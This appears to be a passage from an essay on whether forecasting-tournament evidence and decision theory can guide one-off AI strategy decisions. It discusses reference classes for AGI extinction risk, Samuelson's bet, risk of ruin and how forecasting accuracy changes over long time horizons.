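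The choice of questions limits what the scores can prove. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), three of the tournament's researchers reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues. They explain that the tournament used only events that expert question writers had judged 10% to 90% likely. It left out questions that were nearly impossible to forecast, such as whether the stock market would rise the next day, and questions that were too easy, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people the next day. The experts therefore had at least a rough idea of each probability before anyone made a forecast. An event that some informed people put at 10% and others at one in a million would have been hard to place in that range. The researchers expect their methods to improve forecasts less as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows at what point the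 improvement stops.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue for making such forecasts anyway. Taleb and colleagues want strong precautions against risks that could ruin a whole system, but not against frivolous ones, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that someone has to distinguish the two. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and anyone who dismisses those stories while taking others seriously is already judging how probable each one is. This is close to Ramsey's view that actions reveal degrees of belief. A laboratory that delays a model by six weeks, rather than by six months or not at all, has acted as if the danger justified about that much delay, and stating the probability behind that choice at least lets other people criticize it.

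The blogger Scott Alexander gives a broader defense of assigning probabilities to one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that someone who can't say "5%" will say "very unlikely", which expresses the same opinion less clearly. He also argues that a probability doesn't need to show how much the person giving it knows. For someone who doesn't know which way a biased coin leans, it has a 50% chance of landing heads, just as a fair coin does. People who want to know how much evidence is behind a number can ask.

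Alexander also claims that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The second claim is more convincing than the first. Dividing the future into "destroyed" and "not destroyed" gives 50%, but dividing it into "destroyed", "harmed" and "unharmed" gives one-third by the same reasoning, a difficulty Hájek raises for equally likely cases. Alexander has a stronger argument when he considers a professional forecasting team whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time, since an oil trader would do better using its numbers than random ones. But that record covers events like impeachments, and no such record supports his own figure of 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100.

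A different defense is that such probabilities are useful because of the nearer events they commit people to. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 10%. They can also forecast whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid within five years. Ana gives this a 1% chance and says it would raise her estimate of a catastrophe to 5%. Ben gives it an 80% chance and would go up only to 11%, because he expects it already. Coherence ties these answers together:

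P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | attack) × P(attack) + P(catastrophe | no attack) × P(no attack)

For Ben, the first product is 0.11 × 0.8, or 8.8%. The remaining 1.2% has to come from the 20% chance of no attack, so his estimate should fall to 6% if five years pass without one. That outcome would also count against him as a forecaster, since Ana thought it 99% likely and he thought it 20% likely. The formula can also expose contradictions. If Ana had put the catastrophe at one in a million but said that the attack would raise it to one in a thousand, the first product alone would be one in 100,000, ten times her stated total.

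The events leading up to a unique event can help forecasters update its probability even when it has no obvious reference class. On Metaculus, the crowd's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. For AI catastrophe, though, two people could agree about cyberattacks, the speed of progress and every other event of the next ten years, and still differ by a factor of a hundred on the probability that very capable AI would then kill everyone. No earlier event tests that last step until it is close.

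### An attempt to find the classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did what Narayanan and Kapoor consider hopeless and collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities beyond those of people across most kinds of thinking. He describes the work as rough and intends the results as priors, starting points that people should adjust for arguments specific to AI. These are his estimates of the chance of extinction over 50 years:

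| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and similar | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Human extinctions so far (none) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
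| AI systems to date | Recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | near 0 to 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The species class illustrates the reference class problem, because the same extinctions give different estimates depending on which group of species AI is compared with. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, so if humans are the right comparison for AI, the estimate is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has caused extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Humans are also one of roughly 450 species of primate, and the average for a primate is 0.1%.

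Inventions pose a different problem, because none has yet caused human extinction and nobody would be left to record it if one had. A base rate of zero would be too confident, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1). A list of about 80 inventions gives 0.6% and a list of seven gives about 6%, close to the two ends of his range. The result therefore depends on how many inventions one thinks would have looked threatening at the time. It also depends on the correction, since another common version, 1/(*n* + 2), nearly doubles the estimate for a long list.

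He then combined the classes, giving the most weight to species, the next most to known extinction threats and much less to the others. The weighted arithmetic mean for 50 years was 3.75%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, was 0.032%, more than 100 times lower. Very small estimates lower the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.1%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure. At least one entry must be wrong, since the geometric mean for AI systems to date is higher than the largest estimate in that class.

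The guarantee under the log score covers both kinds of mean, so we can't use the mathematics of averaging to choose between 3.75% and 0.032%. No past results show which formula better suits forecasts of AI extinction, and here the choice matters as much as most disagreements about AI.

Freitas-Groff's prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the reference classes. His range for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would come to control is 5% to 60%, which is much narrower in relative terms.

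### What so wide a range can guide

The high end of the extinction range is about 1,700 times the low end, but the range can still settle some decisions. With 8 billion people alive, a measure that removed one-hundredth of the risk would save an expected 8,000 lives at the low end and about 13 million at the high end, leaving aside future generations. The measure is worth taking anywhere in the range if it costs less than the value of saving 8,000 lives, and never worth taking if it costs more than the value of saving 13 million. Freitas-Groff also uses the range to answer people who dismiss the danger as a vanishingly small chance of an enormous loss, and he finds that most of the reference classes don't support better-than-even odds of extinction.

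Most contested decisions probably fall between those figures. The calculation also relied on an assumption, not drawn from any reference class, that the measure removes one-hundredth of the risk. If people disagree about whether a delay reduces the danger or increases it by letting a less careful rival get ahead, they can use the range to judge how much is at stake but not whether to delay.

It is also somewhat unclear what the range describes. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to divert one, then estimate how much a diversion program would help. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that works. A probability of extinction by 2070 therefore includes guesses about what laboratories and governments will do, possibly including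 the decision it is supposed to inform.

The range covers only the classes that one researcher thought of and found plausible, so it isn't a confidence interval. Someone who thinks only the arrival of humans resembles the arrival of superhuman AI will start near 50%. People who complain that rivals just trade classes back and forth call this "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff admits that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large" but thinks the exercise is informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or a low number. In his list, only the human effect on large animals leads to a probability well above 50%. Two people who disagree can then argue about specific classes instead of their overall probabilities, though the list doesn't show who is right.

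Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is more worried about the method's prestige. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he writes that "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class and ignoring the details of the case. He then lists other things he has heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, distrusting ideas that sound weird and taking an intuitive average of several methods. He puts one well-known model of AI timelines on both this list and his list of things people call the "inside view". He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involve reference classes.

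The evidence for reference classes doesn't automatically support the rest of that list. Averaging several methods by intuition is very close to the advice whose application to AI strategy is in question. Kokotajlo says that mixing outside and inside views with intuitive weights is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments. He doesn't reject any of the methods and asks only that people name the one they are using. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, much of Freitas-Groff's species class is an analogy, since nearly all the extinctions in it trace back to a single species.

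### Ranges in place of single numbers

Someone who finds both 3.75% and 0.032% arbitrary might prefer to report the whole range between them, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The lower end is the most the person would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the lowest price at which they would sell one. They would not trade at prices in between. Supporters of ranges would answer Alexander's coin example by giving the fair coin exactly 50% and the coin of unknown bias something like 10% to 90%, so that the forecasts reflect the difference in knowledge.

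The main objection to probability ranges is that they don't give good enough guidance on what to do. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this in 2010 with a pair of bets on the same event, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. The first bet is unfavorable if the probability is above 60%, and the second is unfavorable if it is below 40%. Someone with a range of 10% to 90% may turn down both, even though taking both would have earned $5 whatever happened. Someone with a single probability, whatever it was, would have accepted at least one of them.

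Defenders can reply that a sensible person considers the two bets as a package. That works when both are known in advance, but a laboratory rarely knows which decisions it will face next year. Defenders can also add a rule, such as choosing the action whose worst expected result across the range is best. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a laboratory following this rule would evaluate a costly precaution that nearly eliminates the risk as if the risk were 1 in 6. The decision then depends on the most pessimistic reference class, and dropping that class changes it, so people must again argue about which classes belong in the set.

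A less radical option is to give a single number and report separately how firm it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who observe that two forecasts with the same probability can have very different policy implications. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI extinction do badly on the first two. The third question is the most useful to someone considering a delay. Six weeks of security and alignment tests give a reason to wait if their results could move the estimate from 3% to 0.1% or to 10%, but not if no result would change it.

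## Whether different one-off decisions can count as a series

The tournament's researchers tested procedures, such as averaging a trained team's forecasts, on hundreds of questions that had little in common. Luck could decide the result on a question that came up once, such as Serbia's candidacy, but it would tend to even out over hundreds. A laboratory, government or funder also makes many decisions that have little in common, most of them only once. If a procedure does well on average over such varied one-off questions, an institution has a reason to use it for all its decisions, including those about AI strategy. This is probably the best argument for applying the tournament evidence to them, because it doesn't require a precedent for each decision.

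### The argument from a series of unlike decisions

Tetlock and colleagues report that over the whole tournament, their program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (more accurate) than those of the official control group, rival research teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The questions ranged from the fall of the Assad regime in Syria to the gap between German and Spanish bond yields.

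The 2021 book *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, applies similar reasoning to decisions. Mishra (2022), in *Book Review*, quotes its maxim that "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once". Mishra adds that noise in singular decisions accumulates. If a company is too reckless in one decision and too timid in the next, the two mistakes don't cancel out.

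The philosopher Michael Zhao gives a more careful version of the argument in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while another will certainly save 400. The risky response has the higher expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), at 500 lives against 400, but many people would choose the safe one. Over 100 independent outbreaks, always choosing the risky response has a 97.2% chance of saving more people than always choosing the safe one, and nearly everyone would want health agencies to take the risk each time.

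Zhao argues that decisions of different kinds can count as a series as long as the series is long, the outcomes are independent, and no single decision has stakes that swamp the rest. Anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse will then prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher expected value. Zhao's example of extraordinary risk aversion is a person who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one in 1,000 chance of losing $10. Someone less risk-averse who still picks the safe option each time ends up with a set of choices they would have rejected as a whole, so Zhao concludes that they should judge each choice as part of the set.

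### Samuelson's bet

Economists have argued for decades about whether someone who would refuse a risk once can be justified in taking it many times. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson describes offering colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets.

The colleague's preference is easy to understand. A single bet has an expected gain of $50 and a 50% chance of a loss. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and Stefánsson calculates in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that the chance of losing money overall is only about one in 2,300.

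Samuelson considered it a fallacy to refuse a single bet but accept a series of a hundred. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth that the series could lead to. After 99 bets, the colleague would refuse the hundredth. The 99th would then be the last bet, so the colleague would refuse it too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Samuelson proved that a person who maximizes expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to them) can't refuse the single bet at all those levels of wealth and still accept the hundred.

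We can also reverse this argument. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* points out that a casino willing to take a hundred $100 bets would not refuse one. Some economists have therefore concluded that the colleague's mistake was to refuse the single bet.

Others question the theorem's assumptions. Refusing the same bet at every level of wealth is a strong condition, and Samuelson warned in a footnote that the theorem may not hold without it. *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) notes that *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) gave examples of people who maximize expected utility and refuse one gamble but accept many. This is consistent with Samuelson's theorem, because a person who refused the bet at every level of wealth would be about as cautious as the people Zhao excludes.

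Stefánsson objects to a different step. The proof assumes that if a person wouldn't want an extra bet whatever the results of the earlier ones, they can't want it as part of the package. But someone who cares about how risky the whole package is can reject that assumption, since that risk isn't a feature of any one result. Stefánsson concludes that turning down the single bet need not be irrational.

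People choose differently when they expect to repeat a gamble. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked 55 students to choose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. The students took the likely prize in about 60% of choices when they imagined playing once, and in about 43% when they imagined playing ten times. The study doesn't show whether repetition should change their choices.

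The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that long-run reasoning doesn't apply to single choices. Tversky and Bar-Hillel replied in *Risk* (1983) that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and that moving this point can reverse their preferences. On that account, the colleague's refusal may depend on whether the colleague considers a single $100 loss or total wealth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists problems with the long-run argument for maximizing expected utility, including that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, with different possible outcomes each time. It then presents an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain conditions, such as preferring A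 to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The proof covers gambles the person will face only once, although philosophers dispute whether rationality requires all of the conditions.

People can still take risk into account. If utility is the square root of the money won, $100 for certain has a utility of 10, while a 50% chance of $200 has an expected utility of 7.1. So a laboratory can reasonably weigh probabilities in a decision it will make only once and still be cautious. Zhao's series is supposed to add a reason for cautious decision-makers to take favorable risks.

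Samuelson also thought that the colleague had asked for the wrong thing. Taking 100 bets adds risks together, whereas the colleague should have asked to divide one bet into 100 smaller ones, each winning $2 or losing $1. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, shows the difference:

| | Expected gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One bet of $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 |
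| 100 bets of $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| 100 bets of $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 |

A funder can divide its risk in this way by giving 100 grants of $50,000 to unrelated safety projects instead of $5 million to one. Publishing a model's weights doesn't allow this, because nobody can reduce the risk by withdrawing part of the release afterwards.

### When one decision outweighs the rest

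Even a long series may not even out much luck if the stakes are unequal. Suppose the result of each decision is its stake multiplied by a random amount, and that these amounts are independent and equally variable. For stakes *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the effective number of decisions is

effective number = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)² / (*s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ²)

The variance of the total result is proportional to the sum of the squared stakes. The standard deviation per unit staked is therefore the standard deviation for a single decision divided by the square root of the effective number of decisions. When the stakes are equal, the effective number is the actual number of decisions.

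| Stakes | Effective number | Standard deviation per unit staked, compared with one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 decisions of 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 of 1 and one of 10 | 60.5 | 13% |
| 100 of 1 and one of 100 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 100 of 1 and one of 1,000 | 1.2 | 91% |

In the last row, the large decision accounts for 99.99% of the variance. The hundred small decisions don't make its result any safer. The final figure is below 100% only because the small decisions add 10% to the total stake.

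Zhao accepts that the argument fails in such a case, and also for someone near the end of life who has few decisions left. Anthropic's choices about office leases and product prices may form a long series, but a choice that affects the chance of human extinction would matter far more than all of them. How much more depends on the probability of extinction. Freitas-Groff's range for that probability is so wide that two people could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether a training delay is one decision among many or effectively the only one.

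The outcomes also have to be independent. In Zhao's example, if a single coin toss settles all 100 of Samuelson's bets, the colleague either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, and the series is no safer than one large bet. A laboratory is in much the same position if it bases every choice on the same belief about how hard advanced AI will be to control.

Unequal stakes also make a forecasting record less informative. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall, because a fall, though unlikely, could be very large. If the market has an 80% chance of rising 1% and a 20% chance of falling 10%, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of a rise is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who buys loses 1.2% on average. Tetlock and Taleb had already written together, in *On the Difference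 between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), that yes-or-no questions capture most real risks poorly because real losses vary in size.

The gap can be large when extreme events dominate. In one distribution Taleb uses, events above any high threshold average nearly eight times the threshold. If deaths from some type of disaster followed that distribution, someone who knew the exact chance of more than a million deaths and multiplied it by a million would underestimate the expected deaths from disasters that large almost eightfold.

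A long run of good results can hide a risk of eventual ruin. Lopes simulated 100 businesses that each sold a gamble for $100. The gamble's prize doubled with each coin toss until the coin landed heads. Its expected payout is infinite, so the businesses would eventually go bankrupt, but Wedell and Bockenholt report that 90 of them were still in profit after a million sales each.

### Losses that end the series

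The effective number describes how luck evens out among people who keep making decisions, but some losses leave no chance to make another. Suppose each of 100 decisions carries an independent 1% chance of ruin. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a longer series makes ruin more likely. Tournament forecasters never face this risk, because someone who badly misjudges one question can still answer the next.

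Gamblers learn to limit their stakes for this reason. Suppose a player can repeatedly double or lose a stake with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything in each of ten rounds multiplies the player's expected wealth about sixfold, but leaves only a 0.6% chance of ending with any money. The investment firm Elm Wealth describes a rule for avoiding this, which is to stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of current wealth in each round, where *p* is the probability of winning. In this example the fraction is 20%, and a player with the typical six wins and four losses finishes 22% richer. The rule assumes that each extra dollar matters less as a person gets richer, and someone who cared only about expected wealth would still stake everything.

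Kahneman recommended treating small favorable gambles as a series, telling oneself "you win a few, you lose a few". According to Margin Notes, a site of reading notes, he set three conditions: the gambles must be independent, the losses must not threaten one's total wealth, and the gambles must not be long shots. A decision that could contribute to an AI catastrophe fails the second condition and may well fail the other two.

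Pooling decisions across institutions doesn't help with a catastrophe either. Zhao suggests that we can also judge a choice as part of the set that all decision makers face, which makes sense for disease agencies because a failure in one city doesn't stop the others. Similarly, Samuelson explains that insurers reduce each owner's risk by sharing it among more people. But if one laboratory's model killed everyone, it would end every other laboratory's series too, and nobody would be left to absorb the loss.

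Because of rivals, delaying can also carry a risk of ruin, so it doesn't follow that a laboratory should always delay. The laboratory still has to compare that risk with the risk of going ahead.

### The best choice and the chance of a good result

People who defend transfer can accept all of this and still recommend the procedure. A patient choosing between an operation with a 90% survival rate and one with an 80% rate should take the first, other things being equal, even though they may die and will have only one surgery, so their luck can't even out.

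The effective number affects how confident a person can be of a good result, but not which choice is best in expectation. If it is 1.2, a laboratory that decides well may still get a terrible outcome, and it can't count on its other decisions to compensate. More accurate forecasting is still better when the effective number is low. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the advantage of accuracy with rough figures based on the tournament. If forecasters set their alarms to catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 50% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 67%. That advantage applies to each alarm, however few there are.

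But this reply works only if the procedure's advantage extends to the large decision. Suppose one procedure gets 70% of small decisions right but only 40% of large ones, while another gets 55% of both right. Over 100 decisions of stake 1 and one of stake 1,000, the first gets about 70 decisions right on average and the second about 56. Weighted by stakes, the expected totals are 470 for the first and 605 for the second. A tournament that counts every question equally would rank the first procedure higher, but an institution that used that procedure would be less likely to get the large decision right.

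This is the reference class problem again, applied to procedures instead of events. The patient's survival rates come from similar operations, whereas the tournament's scores come from questions about events that experts had judged neither very likely nor very unlikely. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their selection and training methods produce teams that can handle rare, extreme risks. Without such a test, the tournament record is some reason to prefer the procedure for a large decision, since no rival procedure has a better record on such decisions, but it is a much weaker reason than one might expect from hundreds of scored questions.

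## How forecasting accuracy changes with the time horizon

Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, but the effects that matter most in an AI strategy decision may take years or decades to appear. The third premise of the inference from tournaments is that people who forecast well over months also forecast better than others over these longer periods. Evidence on this is scarce, partly because long-range forecasts can't be scored for years or decades.

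### Expert Political Judgment

People who doubt the premise usually cite an earlier project that Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two within their own field and two outside it. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock asked for forecasts over one or two years and over a longer period, usually three to five years.

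In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of these experts "declined toward chance five years out". It is easy to misread this as saying that their accuracy reached chance. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting in 2019, found that the decline was smaller than he had assumed on first hearing the claim. The notes to his review, which the funder Open Philanthropy published, give Tetlock's figures:

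| | Calibration score (lower is better) | Discrimination score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in their own field, shorter range | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts in their own field, longer range | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Forecasters outside their field, shorter range | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Forecasters outside their field, longer range | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The calibration score measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. A score of 0.01 means an average gap of about 10 percentage points, and 0.04 means a gap of about 20. Every group's score corresponded to a gap of roughly 15 points at both ranges. The discrimination score measures how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't. By this measure, experts had little skill in their own field even at the shorter range, where they predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes. At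 the longer range they predicted 13%, about a fifth less.

At the longer range, the specialists also lost their advantage over people forecasting outside their field. They discriminated no better and were slightly worse calibrated. This should worry a laboratory that picks advisers for their credentials, but it is less relevant to one that picks them for past accuracy, as the Good Judgment Project did.

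The book couldn't show how accuracy changes beyond five years, because only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had resolved by then. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this gap in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and add that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators, but the project didn't find that they did no better than chance overall. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper on whether effects in the far future are too unpredictable to guide us, cites the book more carefully, for the claim that experts do little better than chance in some contexts.

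### Why old predictions are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser hoped to avoid the wait by scoring predictions that people had made decades ago. He collected examples and commissioned a study that aimed for at least 400 predictions with horizons of ten years or more, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the predictions were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Even precise predictions could be hard to check. For a 1967 prediction about the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the study found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

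Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence, but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Without a simple method to compare against, such as extending the existing trend, nobody can tell whether a correct prediction was impressive or obvious. Most forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody seems to have planned to check. Few studies assigned people to methods at random, so most can't show which methods worked.

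The commissioned study also introduced problems by treating every prediction as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, someone in 1975 described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study scored this prediction as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Muehlhauser also questioned how much a funder could learn from even Tetlock's careful work. Tetlock wrote questions with clear answers and available base rates. Open Philanthropy's staff mostly made imprecise forecasts, because the factors that mattered most to a grant were nearly impossible to state precisely, and they rarely had good base rates. Muehlhauser thought this was a reason to expect lower accuracy than Tetlock found, other things being equal. In their favor, the staff knew Tetlock's results, many had trained in calibration, and some grants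 relied on stable long-run trends. A funder choosing a line of AI safety research is in much the same position.

### Comparing like with like

A tournament with many questions seems to allow an easier test, plotting accuracy against the time left before each question closes. The notes published by Open Philanthropy describe such a chart, from an unpublished report on the Good Judgment Project's second to fourth seasons. The chart's measure of accuracy is roughly the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

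About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5, which indicates no skill, while superforecasters scored well above it. Superforecasters were also about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods. If so, it supports the third premise, since skill that researchers had identified on short questions still made a difference a year out.

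The points on such a chart come from different questions. Only a question that stays open for more than a year can have a forecast from 375 days before closing. Long-range forecasts will look better than they should if the organizers left questions about stable situations open longest, and worse if they left the hardest questions open longest. So the flat stretch between 125 and 375 days could reflect lasting skill or just easier questions.

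Platforms such as Metaculus also host questions that run for decades. A question about whether something will happen by 2050 can resolve yes next year, but usually can't resolve no until 2050. Scoring only the resolved questions therefore overrepresents events that happened early, and makes forecasters who gave those events low probabilities look worse than they are.

Asking the same people about the same subject over several time horizons is a better way to measure how accuracy changes. Tetlock did this in *Expert Political Judgment* for horizons of up to five years, and a side project extended the comparison to 25 years.

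### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and other actors was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one test explosion as proof. In 1997, he asked 34 people about a similar list and about 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as Russia taking territory from Ukraine or Quebec leaving Canada. The last forecasts resolved in 2022.

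The researchers counted people as specialists if the topic was a large part of their professional work. There were four proliferation specialists in 1988. In 1997 there were 11, plus nine specialists in borders. The other forecasters were highly educated generalists. Forecasters had about a minute per country and chose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

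Brier scores are on the ordinary scale:

| Topic and horizon | How often the event happened | Score of the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
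| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that forecasters' error grew by about 0.002 a year for proliferation and 0.005 for borders. Some of this growth would have occurred without any loss of skill, because longer periods contain more events, and events are harder to predict when they are neither very rare nor very common. The score from forecasting the base rate alone worsened by 0.08 on both topics between the 5-year and 25-year horizons.

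Comparing the forecasters with the base rate partly corrects for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at ten years and about an eighth lower at 25. On proliferation, the specialists' error was about two-thirds lower at ten years and half lower at 25. So skill shrank between 10 and 25 years, and much more on borders than on proliferation. The comparison is demanding because the base rate is the frequency that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

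Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists only on nuclear proliferation. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened, slightly less than the non-specialists' 41%. The researchers suggest that knowledge about how to build a bomb rests on firmer science than knowledge about why borders move.

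The proliferation result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the 12% base rate comes from counting Pakistan and North Korea in both surveys. Anyone who was worried about South Asia and North Korea in 1997 would have scored well. To check whether a near miss could have reversed the result, the researchers scored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb. The specialists' lead grew slightly.

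In the 1997 forecasts, specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and non-specialists put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the non-specialists' 0.73. As long as a catastrophe doesn't happen, the people who gave it the lowest probability get the best scores, so someone who uses those scores to pick advisers on AI catastrophe will tend to pick people who think it unlikely.

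### Averaging at 25 years

The benefit of combining forecasts is the finding most favorable to applying tournament evidence to one-off AI strategy decisions. Tetlock and colleagues drew random groups of different sizes from the forecasters and combined each group's answers. On both topics and at every horizon, combining enough forecasts gave a better score than the typical individual or the base rate. Combining helped most at 25 years, and the combined forecast tended to beat a larger share of individual forecasters as the horizon lengthened.

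At 5 and 10 years, the best method of combining forecasts treated some of the disagreement between forecasters as private knowledge and adjusted the average accordingly. At 25 years, the plain average was slightly better. The researchers suggest that specialized knowledge still helps over ten years, but that disagreements at 25 years may be mostly noise, which a plain average removes efficiently.

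Part of this finding follows from the equation for averaging, by which a larger gain at 25 years means that people disagreed more about the distant future. The average itself was no more accurate at 25 years than at five. But it also beat a base rate taken from hindsight and most of the individual forecasters, which the equation didn't guarantee. Both results suggest that the forecasters' errors still differed enough at 25 years for averaging to be worthwhile.

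Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results. They chose variables that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing in 25 years, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also fitted curves to the growth in error and extrapolated them. On borders, the projected error reaches that of always answering 50% just after 50 years, while on proliferation the specialists' projected error stays below that level for a century. These projections assume that the next century will be about as orderly as the years from 1988 to 2022.

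### How risk adds up over time

A forecast for 25 years should be consistent with the same person's forecast for five. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war gives a 63.4% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), just as 100 decisions with a 1% chance of ruin each leave a 37% chance of survival. Adding up the annual chances would overstate the risk as 100%, and someone who thinks only of the average year might say 1%, which is far too low.

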